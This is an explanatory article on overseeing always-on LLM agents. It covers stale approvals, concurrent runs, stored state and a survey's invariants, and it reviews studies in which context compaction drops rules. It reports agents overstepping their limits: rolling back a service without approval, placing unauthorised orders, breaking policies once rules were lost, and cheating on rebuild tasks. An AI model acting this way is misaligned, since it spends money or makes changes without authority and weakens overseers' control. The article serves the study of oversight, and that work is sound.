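# Overseeing always-on AI agents that act continuously instead of turn by turn

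## What is an always-on agent?

An always-on agent is a software assistant, built around a large language model (LLM), that can start work without anyone asking it to. When an email arrives or a timer runs out, for example, the agent works with the tools and accounts open to it, saves what it will need later and stops until the next trigger. It can repeat this cycle for months, with nobody watching for most of that time. During 2026, Google, OpenAI and other companies added such agents to products for ordinary subscribers.

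People learned to supervise AI systems in chat, where a person types a message, reads the answer and decides what to ask for next. Each exchange is called a turn, and the person checks the system's work as part of reading its answers. An always-on agent does much of its work without anyone reading its output as it goes. Computer scientists have long used runtime verification to check programs while they run, including programs that never finish. It is an obvious candidate for overseeing always-on agents, but how well it fits depends on how an agent works.

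### From a language model to an agent

A language model takes text as input and produces more text. Training fixes its internal parameters, and in ordinary use it retains nothing from one call to the next. Anything meant to influence its output, such as the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, must therefore be in the input. The input has a maximum length, called the context window.

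An LLM agent is a language model connected to tools by an ordinary program, called the harness, which runs the model in a loop. Suppose a bookkeeper at a small company asks an accounts agent to pay a printing company's latest invoice. The model can only write text, but the developers have given it a list of tools with a short description of each. It can therefore output a tool call, a structured request to a program outside the model, in this case to look up the printing company in the supplier database. The harness carries out the lookup, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The model may then output a second tool call to send the payment. The loop continues until the model produces a plain answer, here a message telling the bookkeeper that the money has left the account.

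The session is the transcript of messages and tool calls that accumulates as the agent works. In a short chat, the session and the contents of the context window are the same text. On a long job, the transcript outgrows the window, and the harness replaces the older history with a shorter summary, a process called compaction. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps the session in its agent-hosting service as a durable log outside the context window, so the harness can retrieve earlier events, such as the few before a particular moment. Without such a log, the details that compaction removes are lost. Even with one, the model may choose its next action from a summary that lacks a detail the log still holds.

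An ordinary agent resets when its job ends. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 435 works, calls this design episodic. The agent receives one task, works on it, and loses everything it gathered when the task ends. This makes it easier to judge whether the agent is safe, because its past doesn't matter. If the current prompt is clean and the agent has authority for its current tool calls, the agent is behaving well.

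### Waking, acting and sleeping

An always-on agent uses the same loop of model and tools as a turn-by-turn agent. According to Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), the difference is in the machinery around the loop, which controls when the agent wakes, what carries over between runs and how the work reaches the user. The agent seems always on to the user, but it spends most of its time asleep, with no process calling the model. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that hosts such agents, says in its documentation page *Long-running agents* that the agent "exists continuously but runs intermittently". On Cloudflare's platform, an agent's process shuts down after about two idle minutes, while its data stay in a database. Ten thousand agents that are each active one per cent of the time need computing power for only about a hundred at any moment, so leaving an agent on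 costs little.

Suppose the accounts assistant now works this way. At 16:00 on a Monday, the printer emails an invoice for 1,800 euros. The email is an event, and it goes into the assistant's inbox. A background program picks it up and starts a run, Anthropic's term for one stretch of work between waking and going back to sleep. Within a session, the model reads the invoice, looks up the printer and sends the manager a request for approval. The manager may take hours to reply, so the assistant saves a note that the invoice awaits approval, and the run ends.

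The manager's reply at 17:20 is a new event and starts a new run. The model starts this run without any record of the afternoon, so the harness has to provide one. Cloudflare lists three ways to do so. The harness can replay the whole message history, which is simple but makes the model process all of it again. It can load a short summary that the agent saved before going to sleep. Or it can load a structured plan with the current step marked ("step 3 of 7, waiting for approval"), which Cloudflare considers the most robust. The choice affects oversight as well as cost because it determines what information the model has about the earlier work when it sends the money.

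Anthropic divides the machinery into five parts: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox.

The event inbox is a durable list, usually a database table, where each source records its events. If sources called the agent directly, two events that arrived together could start two competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. A worker program reads from the list, tracks which events it has dealt with and can discard duplicates, so that an invoice that arrives twice does not lead to two payments. Duplicates are common because many events come as webhooks, automatic messages that one online service sends to another when something changes, and the sending service may try again if it gets no acknowledgement.

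Timers let the agent wake when nothing has happened outside. They must be kept in durable storage, because a timer held in memory is lost when the process shuts down. An agent can also set timers for itself. In one of Cloudflare's examples, an agent submits a video job to an outside service, sleeps, and wakes to check on it after a minute and then at growing intervals of up to ten minutes. A decision the agent made in an earlier run directly causes those later runs.

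Memory is what the agent deliberately keeps from run to run, such as a supplier's usual payment terms or the list of invoices still waiting for approval. Permissions determine which tools and accounts a run may use. They can constrain the harness without the model handling any secret. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes scheduled agents whose working environment holds only a placeholder for a password or key. The real one is added at the edge of the network, and only to requests going to an approved address. The outbox delivers results and questions to a user who is somewhere else, and many users will read no other part of the work.

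### The products of late 2026

Anthropic attributes the recent revival of the idea to falling prices and to models that are better at judging when to check in with the user. It gives no figures for the improvement in judgement, but reports that its Opus 5.5 model cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5 on a benchmark of long coding jobs, compared with 40% less on typical work.

OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, the launch announcement of 29 September 2026, describes dots as "always-on agents". Each dot works on a separate cloud computer with a web browser, and a user can link it to any of over 4,000 apps, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026). Plus subscribers worldwide have been able to have one since 2 December, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Google's agent, Gemini Spark, runs on the company's servers and works even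 when the user's laptop is closed, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark*. Its tasks start at set times or when a condition is met, such as the arrival of an email, and Google also uses the name Tasks in Gemini. Claude has routines, which Anthropic describes as standing work that a user sets up in a workplace chat channel, such as a daily status report, a watch on other channels, or a reaction whenever a particular code change gets a review. Anyone in the channel can edit or disable a routine, and it keeps running if its creator leaves the organisation. OpenClaw, by contrast, runs on users' own machines. A permanently running program, the gateway, queues messages, timers, webhooks and internal events for the agent. According to Alpha Insights, an explainer site, OpenClaw seems alive because inputs keep arriving while nobody is typing.

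### Two definitions

Companies that make always-on agents emphasize unprompted work when describing them. OpenAI says Dots "find ways to help before you ask", for instance by noticing that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now 300 dollars cheaper and preparing a refund request. Google promises work that gets done while the user sleeps.

Ding and colleagues call an agent always-on if its behaviour depends on state it accumulated earlier, beyond the current prompt or task, whether or not it ever runs unasked. They define state broadly to include memories, lists of open commitments, permissions, stored credentials and the conditions that will wake the agent next, because stored information of this kind can authorise actions. A saved credential can grant access long after the user meant it to lapse, and a months-old summary can override fresh evidence because the retrieval system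 ranks it higher. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani makes a similar distinction between an agent whose process runs for hours or days and one whose identity outlives any single task, though he adds that the meanings overlap in practice.

Some real systems count as always-on under one definition but not another. One of the survey's examples of an always-on agent is a coding assistant that remembers a project's conventions for weeks. But if it works only when a programmer types to it, the programmer still starts every piece of work and is there to read the result. A weekly compliance scan starts without a prompt, but it may have no memory of earlier runs. On Anthropic's platform, each scheduled run starts a new session, and the scan may save nothing for the next one. Nobody watches such a scan, but a reviewer can judge any run in full without looking at the others.

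Oversight gets hard when an agent has both features, because it acts with nobody present and whether the action is acceptable depends on what happened in other runs, perhaps days ago. Anthropic's phrase "stateful and proactive" combines the two. From here on, an always-on agent is an LLM agent that wakes on events or timers and whose later actions depend on state kept from earlier runs. The boundary is a little soft, because a nightly job that pays bills and saves no notes still leaves less money in the account for the next night. Ding and colleagues insist that outside effects like these must remain traceable to the records that authorised them.

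### Programs that never finish

Programs that respond continuously to their surroundings existed long before always-on agents. *On the Development of Reactive Systems* (Harel and Pnueli, 1985) named them reactive systems and contrasted them with transformational systems, which take an input, compute a result and stop. A payroll program is transformational. It turns hours and wages into a list of salaries, and it is correct if the list is right. A lift controller is reactive, and it has no final output to check. It is correct if it always responds properly, so that the doors never open between floors and every call eventually brings a lift. Such requirements concern the order and timing of events.

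(Product writers use the word almost the other way round. When Google contrasts Spark with "a reactive assistant", it means a chatbot that waits for questions.)

A single chat turn looks transformational, because it takes a request and returns an answer that the person who asked can inspect. The always-on accounts assistant is a reactive system. It will never hand over a finished result, only a growing sequence of emails, lookups, approvals and payments, so any standard for its conduct has to apply to that sequence. The comparison with the lift is limited, because nobody has written out the model's responses in advance the way engineers did for the lift controller.

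### The accounts assistant and its three rules

The assistant wakes when an email arrives, when a daily timer goes off, or when the bank sends notice that a payment has gone through. It has four tools, which let it look up a supplier, ask the manager for approval, make a payment, and send the supplier a receipt for the payment. The company wants three rules to hold for as long as the assistant is in service.

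- Rule A: no payment without an approval of that payee and that amount in the last 24 hours.
- Rule B: a receipt goes out within one hour of each payment.
- Rule C: at most 5,000 euros leave the account in a day.

On the Monday of the printer's invoice, everything goes well. The manager approves the 1,800-euro payment at 17:20, and the assistant makes it at 17:21. The bank's notice wakes the assistant at 17:50, and it sends the receipt at 17:52, 31 minutes after the payment.

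Small changes to the same day break each rule. Suppose the assistant reads the approval but leaves the payment for the daily timer, which goes off at 18:00 on Tuesday. It saves the note "printer, 1,800 euros, approved", with no time attached. When the new run pays, the approval is 24 hours and 40 minutes old, so the payment violates rule A even though the manager approved this payee and amount. Paying a corrected invoice for 1,850 euros would also violate rule A, however recent the approval, because the manager approved a different amount.

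The assistant can break Rule B without taking any action that a reader could identify as wrong. A hosting platform may stop an agent's process at any moment, because of a crash or a software update, and Cloudflare warns that unfinished work is lost unless the agent has saved its progress. If the process stops just before the assistant sends the receipt, and the assistant hasn't saved a note that one is due, it will have no reason to send it in later runs. It breaks the rule when the hour passes with no tool call in the record to send the receipt.

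In the example for rule C, two more invoices arrive on the Monday, for 1,700 euros each, and the manager approves both. Three separate runs each make one payment to a genuine supplier, for the right amount and within minutes of approval. The three payments total 5,200 euros.

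## What did turn-by-turn use guarantee, and what is lost without it?

Suppose the manager had paid the printer from a chat window instead. The manager types a request, the assistant looks up the printer and proposes a payment of 1,800 euros, and the harness holds the tool call until the manager clicks to approve it. The payment goes out, the assistant reports it, and the manager closes the window. This ordinary exchange provides seven guarantees that an always-on agent doesn't provide automatically. Some come from the way chat software works, and others depend on how attentive the manager is.

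### Who starts the work and who sees it first

Anthropic notes that most AI agents still run only when a user sends a message. With these agents, someone always knows that work has begun and roughly why. The always-on assistant instead starts when an email arrives, and anyone who knows its address can send one.

A person still chooses the triggers. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a user can save a prompt as a routine that runs on a schedule, on a web request or when something changes in a code repository. These routines belong to one user's account, unlike the ones in shared chat channels. The user writes the instructions once, perhaps months before a given run, yet the resulting code changes and messages carry that user's name. The user has given general permission in advance, but the guarantee that came with turn-by-turn use no longer holds for any single run.

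The manager in the chat window could also review the payment before it was made. Always-on products differ in whether they allow such a review. A Claude Code routine runs without approval prompts and can use every tool of a connected service, including tools that change data. By default, it can access every service the user has connected. Consumer products consult the user more. According to *Avatar Intelligence* (2026), Meta's Muse asks before it sends messages or makes purchases, and OpenAI's dots refer decisions that need human judgement to the user.

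The loss is therefore partial, and it depends on which actions the designer makes wait for approval. The accounts assistant holds only payments for approval. It sends receipts without asking, although Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists sent messages as irreversible, alongside financial transactions and deleted data. Asking afterwards doesn't help much, because once an agent has done something irreversible, the exchange is "notification rather than control", as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) puts it.

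### Approvals that go out of date

In the chat window, the manager's click approves one specific tool call, which runs immediately. With the always-on assistant, the approval request and the manager's reply may be hours apart, and a later run has to match them. If two of the printer's invoices are waiting and the manager writes "yes, go ahead", it isn't clear which invoice the manager meant.

A correctly matched approval can still lapse if the facts change. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the accounts assistant. An application approves marking an invoice as paid, and then the company blocks the vendor before the update runs. The approval is genuine and nobody has revoked it, but it was given before the vendor was blocked. Rule A would not catch this, since an approval given an hour ago is well within the 24 hours. The paper's system,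 EffectMatch, ties each approval to the recorded state of the task and to a single execution, so a relevant change cancels it and the agent can't use it twice.

*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) reports a live test of a similar failure. One session read a protected file and queued a change for approval. Meanwhile, a second session obtained its own approval and wrote a newer value to the file. When the first approval came through, the program that carries out approved tool calls confirmed that the requester, file path, type of operation and version of the permissions all matched. It didn't check which version of the file the first session had read, so it overwrote the newer value. The test covered a single execution, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

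Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Cancelling every approval whenever anything changes would also cancel approvals that are still valid. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, describe a data snapshot whose version number goes up after either a routine audit or a failed validation, though only the failed validation makes the snapshot unsafe to use. Similarly, the manager's approval should still hold if the printer's phone number changes, but not if its bank account does. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) recommends rechecking an approval immediately before the action and using it up in the same step.

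Designers can restore much of this guarantee with such measures, so the loss is again partial. Chat had a milder form of the same problem, since a manager who leaves an approval box open overnight and clicks it in the morning is relying on information from the day before.

### One thing at a time, with the rules in view

In The Typical Set's *your agent framework is a chatbot*, Rémi Louf argues that chat-style coding tools have one source of events (the keyboard), one agent and one session. Within that session, no other payment can happen between the assistant's check of the day's spending and the payment that follows.

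With several event sources, runs can overlap. When a programmer updates the same proposed code change twice, a Claude Code routine that watches for updates starts two independent sessions. Suppose the accounts assistant worked this way, and 2,000 euros had already left the account that day when two invoices for 1,800 euros each arrived together. Each run checks the total, finds that its own payment would bring it to 3,800 euros, and pays. Together, the payments bring the day's total to 5,600 euros, over the limit in rule C. An inbox with a single worker would handle the invoices one at a time, so only some designs lose the guarantee that one run finishes before the next starts. Other designs let a single agent observe, reason and act concurrently. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) warns that such an agent may take a harmful action before slower monitoring can step in.

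A short chat also keeps the rules available to both the model and the manager, because nothing has dropped out of the context window and the manager can scroll up to read the conversation. An always-on agent works from whatever the harness loads when a run starts. The harness can load fixed instructions every time, as Claude Code does with a routine's saved prompt. But a rule the manager mentioned in passing, such as "don't pay the printer until the posters arrive", carries over only if an earlier run saved it and a later run retrieves it. Ding and colleagues warn that a summary can lose the exact date or identifier that a later action needs and still score well on tests of overall recall.

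### State that resets and work that ends

In turn-by-turn use, the assistant loses what it gathered in a chat when the manager closes the window. A false account number in an email can mislead it during that chat, but can't affect next week's payments. An always-on agent keeps state by definition, so this guarantee is lost completely, though the harness can limit what passes from one run to the next.

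*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of OpenClaw from late January 2026. The agent wakes at intervals to check email and other sources, and by default these background runs share a session with the user's own conversation. The chat window hides the runs' prompts and tool calls, and it also hides the agent's reply if the agent finds nothing that needs attention. A false claim in an email can therefore enter the conversation's history without the user seeing it. When a user asks an agent to search for something, the answer is likely to come with a reference to check, but a claim from a background run may appear in an answer days later with no reference, as if it were the agent's own knowledge.

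A chat also ends with a result to judge. The manager can see that the right payee got the right amount and that the job is over. An always-on agent's runs end too, and a reviewer can read each transcript, but the fault may not be visible in any of them. The three payments that broke rule C came from three runs that look fine separately, and no transcript shows the missing receipt that broke rule B. Even for one run, a green status in Claude Code's list of runs means only that the session started and exited without an infrastructure error, so the task may still have failed.

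| Guarantee | What supplied it | What removes it | Loss | Did it need an attentive person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person starts the work | The loop waits for a message | Emails, timers, webhooks | Total for each run | No |
| A person can see a proposal first | The harness pauses before acting | Runs without approval prompts | Partial | Yes |
| An approval answers a specific, recent proposal | The click releases one waiting tool call | Delays and changed facts | Partial | Only to judge the content |
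| One thing happens at a time | A single loop | Competing runs | Partial | No |
| The rules are in view | A short session | Compaction, unsaved instructions | Partial | No, for the model |
| State resets | The session ends | Memory kept between runs | Total | No |
| The work ends and someone can judge it whole | A final answer | Work spread over many runs | Total for the history, partial for one run | Yes |

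### The single-episode safety argument

Resetting and ending together support what Ding and colleagues call the single-episode safety argument. Under this argument, a clean prompt and authorised tool calls are enough to judge an agent safe, but this holds only if everything that can influence an action is within the current episode.

Stored state makes the premise false. When the assistant in the example pays at 18:00 on Tuesday, its instructions are clean and it has permission to use the payment tool. The fault is in Monday's note, which has no time attached. Ding and colleagues add that benchmarks for agents that reset can't detect actions that are wrong only because of something inherited from an earlier session.

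The argument always had a gap, because an agent's payments add up even if the agent is reset between them. Three separate chats on the same Monday could have sent out 5,200 euros as easily as three always-on runs, unless the manager remembered the total.

### Five invariants for stored state

Ding and colleagues propose five invariants, properties that every change to the agent's stored state must preserve. They treat each stored item as a record containing its content and details such as who authorised it, where it applies and where it came from.

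- Authority monotonicity: a record may influence an action only while a current, unrevoked permission covers it. Permission may narrow over time but never quietly widen again. The note "printer, 1,800 euros, approved" breaks this invariant if the assistant relies on it after the 24 hours are up.
- Scope non-expansion: no operation may quietly extend a record to new users, tasks or purposes. If compaction turns five separate approvals into "the manager approves printing bills", it has widened their scope.
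- Deletion propagation: a deletion must also reach summaries, search indexes and anything else derived from the record. When the printer changes banks and the manager deletes the old account number, the number mustn't survive in a summary of last month's payments.
- Provenance preservation: a summary may compress a fact but must keep enough of its origin for someone to verify and correct it. An account number from the supplier database deserves more trust than one from an email, and nobody can tell them apart once only the number is left.
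- Rollback traceability: every action must carry a link to the records that justified it. If an account number turns out to be fraudulent, the company can then list the payments that relied on it.

According to Ding and colleagues, an agent that resets satisfies these invariants "vacuously". The invariants constrain what happens to stored records, and a reset leaves no records. This description fits rollback traceability least well, because a payment outlasts the agent's memory of it. In that case the reset helps mainly by shortening the search, since one transcript contains the agent's whole basis for the payment, provided someone has kept that transcript.

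### The survey's corpus and its pilot test

The survey's 435 works suggest that researchers have paid more attention to storing state than to governing it. Ding and colleagues coded each work by the operations it addresses, and a work can count under several. They found 269 works on retrieving stored state, 200 on writing it, and 66 on forgetting it. Only 27 offer a way to roll back decisions that a bad record affected, and none of the 27 reports how often recovery succeeds or what resources it uses. Seventy-two works address authority, meaning what permits a record to influence an action.

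These counts come from a selected collection, and a work that touches on an operation may not do it well. But the selection favoured governance, since most of the search rounds were specifically for work on it. Even so, they raised its share only from about a sixth to about a third. The imbalance is shrinking, as the share of each year's works that deal with forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

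Ding and colleagues accept that the gap may be sensible for disposable state, since an agent can overwrite a wrong preference or an old plan. They argue that credentials, permissions and lists of commitments are different. That seems right for the accounts assistant, which needs a recovery plan for the printer's account number but not for the printer's preferred greeting.

The Always-On Evaluation Protocol (AOEP-v0), a pilot test, measures whether a memory system keeps the information needed for governance. The test program feeds the system one event at a time. In one scenario, a user sets a billing value, the system restarts and receives the same instruction again, a collaborator proposes a different value, and the owner then asks for deletion. The program then sends the system neutral questions about the resulting state and checks the answers against fixed rules, without using a language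 model as judge.

The protocol has two scores. One covers 15 duties, such as reporting the current permission after a revocation, pointing out a conflict or logging a rollback. The other covers 41 prohibitions, such as not revealing a deleted value. Ding and colleagues tested seven systems against nine patterns of faults.

| System | Duties met (of 15) | Prohibitions respected (of 41) |
|---|---|---|
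| Reference program that applies the protocol's rules | 15 | 41 |
| Three systems that store the text of events | 7 each | 40 each |
| Imitation of Mem0, which stores short extracted facts | 4 | 38 |
| The Mem0 software package itself | 3 | 36 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 |

The three text-storing systems scored the same whether they selected recent events, searched for similar ones or put every event into the prompt. They usually recognized that a value had been deleted but failed to track permissions, conflicts and rollbacks. The system with no memory obeyed every prohibition but fulfilled no duties, and resets have a similar effect. A reset keeps a chat agent from misusing last week's approval, but it also makes the agent forget that a receipt is due, so in turn-by-turn use the person had to remember.

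Ding and colleagues call this a pilot, and some of the evidence is weak. The language models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of late 2026. A stronger model might have worked out the current permission from the history when the prompt contained every event. They also didn't test the obvious fix of adding fields for permissions, deletions and trust to one of the failing systems.

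### If people approve by habit

Turn-by-turn use may have guaranteed less oversight than this account suggests. An agent can already take hundreds of actions within one turn, and a user who has to keep approving them may stop reading the requests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe this approval fatigue and argue that it gets worse with time, because relying on automation wears down the skills that oversight requires. Each request uses some of a reviewer's limited attention, and Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, criticises evaluations of approval systems for assuming a perfect reviewer who is always available.

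The objection is right about the guarantees that depend on a person's attention. A manager who clicks "yes" to everything loses little when the proposals stop appearing. Long turns also weaken some of the other guarantees, because an agent's context may be compacted during a turn that lasts for hours, and the agent may lose track of the rules.

Turn-by-turn use has safeguards that work even if the manager approves everything unread. The manager has to be present in the chat window, so no run starts at three in the morning in response to a stranger's email. Each payment immediately follows the manager's click, so no approval is 24 hours and 40 minutes old when the payment is made. A false account number from last week's email isn't in the session.

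The careless manager's chat would have prevented the late payment under rule A. It would not have caught the payment of 1,850 euros, because someone had to notice the amount. It would not have ensured that the receipt went out under rule B. It also would not have kept to the daily limit in rule C, because separate chats share no information. The structure of turn-by-turn use guaranteed only part of what the company wants, and the company always relied on somebody paying attention for the rest.

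Always-on operation could even make human review more careful. An assistant that asks only about payments makes fewer requests than one that asks about every step, so a manager may read each request more closely. Testing this would require data on how people approve requests and interrupt agents.

### What event-driven operation can improve

The kind of chat tool Louf describes loses its history when the user closes the session. Agents with many event sources need a durable log, and he recommends linking each entry to the event that caused it. Someone who asks three weeks later why a file changed can then trace the change to a message, a scheduled job or another agent. The company could trace a payment back through the approval to the invoice in the same way, which is most of what rollback traceability requires.

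A single inbox also provides one place to check every incoming event before the model reads it. Ordinary software can check whether an invoice comes from a known supplier and match each approval to its request. In a chat, the person typing has to do this. The inbox doesn't cover outgoing actions such as payments, which go through tool calls, so checking those requires another control in the harness.

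The inbox also has to receive every event. While Claude Code's routines are in research preview, Anthropic caps how many events per hour the code-hosting service GitHub can send them, and the system drops any above the cap. If the accounts assistant lost a bank notice that way, nothing would trigger it to send the receipt, and its log would have no record of the notice.

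## What has been observed when agents run for days or weeks?

Most of the evidence comes from experiments that simulate a long period of work in one short session. Researchers give an agent a rule, fill its history with routine work, force a compaction and check whether the agent still follows the rule. Other evidence comes from reports by people who gave agents working email accounts and observed them. The experiments can isolate a cause, which the live reports rarely can, but they are a poor substitute for observing an agent over a month.

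### One compaction and nine rules

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, ran the most direct test of how compaction affects whether an agent follows a rule. Each episode takes place in a single session. The agent receives a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and then works through a long series of harmless tasks. Finally, it receives an ordinary request that would break the rule and has to respond with one tool call. A program checks that call for the forbidden effect, such as an outside address in the recipient field, so the count of violations doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. The test program never carries out the calls.

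Five of the nine rules are company policies that a model couldn't guess, such as a spending limit of 100 dollars and a requirement to write emails in English. The other four are safety norms that models often follow without being told, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Seven models from different developers attempted every task three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. When the rule was fully visible, no model broke it. After one compaction, models broke it in 30% of episodes. Models that had never received the rule broke it in 47%, so a single compaction removed nearly two thirds of the benefit of stating the rule.

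After compaction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke the rules in 59% of episodes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19% and GLM-5.1 in none, though each figure rests on only 27 episodes. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company policies but by only 6 for safety norms. Because of their training, most models are reluctant to leak a social security number even when the summary leaves out the rule against it. But a model can't learn from training that one particular company allows 5,000 euros a day, so most of the accounts assistant's rules are the kind that models are much more likely to break after compaction.

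To check whether the missing rule was to blame, rather than models getting careless in long sessions, Chen had a language model judge whether each summary still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where it survived and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. That comparison covers five of the models and mixes ordinary trials with hostile ones, and the judge disagreed with a plain keyword search about one time in six. A smaller test on GLM-5.1 isolates the effect of the missing rule better. The model never broke a rule when given an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens (roughly 4,400 words), but did so 60% of the time when given a summary that left the rule out. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the violations stopped.

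The model that wrote the summary affected compliance with company policies more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 had a good record when it worked from its own summaries, but it broke policies 53% of the time when it worked from summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A developer who switches to another model for summarising to save money could therefore cause a careful agent to break policies more often, even without changing the agent itself.

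As Chen cut the word limit for summaries from 300 to 15, the share that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. Repeated summarising also increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds. The effect also appeared with ready-made components. With a summarising step built in LangGraph, a toolkit for developing agents, DeepSeek-V4's violation rate rose from zero to 65% in a set of 20 trials.

### Putting rules where compaction can't reach them

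Chen also gave the agent the same policies in different ways. After compaction, violations rose by 50 points when the policy came as a user's instruction, by 45 when it came from a memory entry and by 33 when it came from a tool's output. They didn't rise when the policy was in the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions and which the test harness didn't compact. The accounts company can protect rules A, B and C by putting them in the system message. It's harder to protect what the manager says later, such as "don't pay the printer until the posters arrive", because that reaches the model as a user's message or a saved note.

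Chen proposes constraint pinning, which extends the same protection to those later rules. The harness copies each rule into a protected store, restores it word for word after every compaction, and checks that the new context still contains it. This brought violations to zero for all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. It didn't make the agents overcautious, as they completed 99% of the permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule stayed at its original place in the history.

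Pinning works only for a rule that the harness can recognise and quote. The harness might mistake the manager's remark about the posters for a note about scheduling, and Chen leaves implied rules out of scope. Deliberate manipulation also defeated pinned rules in up to 17% of trials, because a model can't reliably tell a genuine policy change from a forged one.

To follow some rules, the model also needs an accurate record of what it has already done. Pinning "at most 5,000 euros a day" keeps the rule in the model's context, but if the summary has lost one of the morning's payments, the model will add up the wrong total. Software outside the model could check the limit against its own record of payments, without relying on the summary.

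### Longer tasks and larger models

Chen used short histories and deliberately tight summaries. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested models on jobs that can take hours, such as rebuilding a program from its documentation or reproducing the results of a research paper. The harness let the history grow to at least 160,000 tokens before compacting it. The rebuilding job has three rules against cheating: the agent mustn't copy the original program, mustn't use the internet and must write an original implementation. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every summary and recorded which of these rules it still included.

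On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The losses grew because each summary builds on the one before it and nothing restates a missing rule. Rules were lost even though the prompt for writing the summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 were missing an average of 0.51 rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. One of the researchers labelled 110 summaries by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts. When the researcher and the judge disagreed, the judge had usually counted a missing rule as present, so the true losses are probably slightly larger.

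Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same on tasks whether compaction came at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. GPT-5.4 went through about fifteen compactions per run at the lower threshold and two at the higher one. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, did worse at reproducing papers when compaction came early.

The researchers attribute this to the agent's progress being saved in files it can reread, while the rules exist only in its context. Similarly, if a summary omits the printer's account number, the accounts assistant can look it up in the supplier database, but it has no tool for recovering the manager's instruction to wait for the posters if that is omitted. A company that judged the assistant by the number of invoices processed would not notice that the instruction was lost.

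Salle and colleagues found the same pattern in recordings of 44 real coding sessions, made with a different harness. When the harness compacted the history, 269 of the users' instructions still applied. The summaries lost 19% of them, including 6% of the descriptions of what to build, 36% of the instructions about how to work, and 37% of the limits on what the agent could change. Salle and colleagues also cite an earlier test by Wang and colleagues, mostly on open-weight models with smaller context windows, in which instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" survived only about 17% of the time.

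None of this proves that losing a rule leads agents to break it. In the rebuilding runs where an agent cheated, the cheating began before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating could instead cause the rule to be lost, since a summary written during cheating may be less likely to restate the rule against it.

### A missing limit and a forbidden action

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested that link in *The Missing Boundary* by running five models 1,800 times in simulated workplaces covering 16 kinds of task, from sorting email to managing databases. They varied how urgent the task was, whether the agent's history still contained the limits on its authority, and whether a forbidden action was technically possible. The agent could always finish the job in a permitted way.

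When a forbidden action was possible, the agents took it in 9% of runs with the limits in view and in 55% without them. Urgency added only about 3 percentage points overall. In ten other kinds of task, the rate was 62% when the limits were missing and the pressure was high, and it fell to zero when the limits were restored.

In one of these tasks, the agents had to return a failing service to an earlier version. The summary kept the goal and the version to restore but left out the instruction to wait for the release owner's approval, and the agents went ahead without approval in all 25 runs. In a purchasing task, which is closer to the accounts assistant's work, they placed a binding order without authority in 20 of 25 runs.

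For four of the tasks, the researchers also compared summaries that preserved the limits with summaries that omitted them. The agents violated the limits in none of the 100 runs with the faithful summaries and in 87% of runs with the others. The researchers omitted the limits deliberately, so the 87% doesn't measure how often ordinary compaction causes violations. The violations are unsurprising, since the agents had no record of the limits, but the experiment also showed that the models seldom stopped to ask for permission when their history didn't mention having it.

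In 28 of the 300 runs (9%), an agent crossed a limit that was plainly in its context. Chen saw no such cases, but Chen's tasks were shorter and ended in a single tool call. Keeping the rule in context lowers the risk but doesn't guarantee that the agent will comply.

### Rules from real projects

In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) took 20 sets of user-written agent instructions from public code repositories and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 shorten them by half, using Claude Code's compaction prompt. Although the prompt asked for every safety rule to be kept word for word, only 53% of the rules remained after one round and 10% after five. Opus 4.7, a larger model, kept 45% after one round.

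One proposed remedy sorts each line by type before compressing the text. It keeps the exact wording of rules and procedures, shortens statements of fact and preferences, and may drop records of past events. If the rules no longer fit, the program reports the result as unsafe. This method preserved every rule when the text was cut to half its original length, and 80% of them when it was cut to a tenth.

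However, those scores count only the rules that the sorting program recognised, and it can miss a rule that reads like a statement of fact. An ordinary classifier recognised sentences like "the patient is allergic to penicillin" as rules 62% of the time. The researchers' improved version, which checks whether removing the sentence would make some action unsafe, recognised 90%. An accounts department produces many such sentences, such as "We are disputing the printer's March invoice", which is an instruction not to pay that invoice.

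| Study | What the models compacted | Rules lost in one compaction | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | Short simulated sessions | 12% to 77%, depending on the length allowed | Violations rose from 0% to 30% |
| Salle and colleagues | Coding jobs lasting hours; real user sessions | About 31% on the jobs, 19% in the user sessions | Scores mostly unchanged; no demonstrated effect on cheating |
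| Ying and colleagues | Simulated workplace tasks | Fixed by the researchers | Violations rose from 0% to 87% on four tasks |
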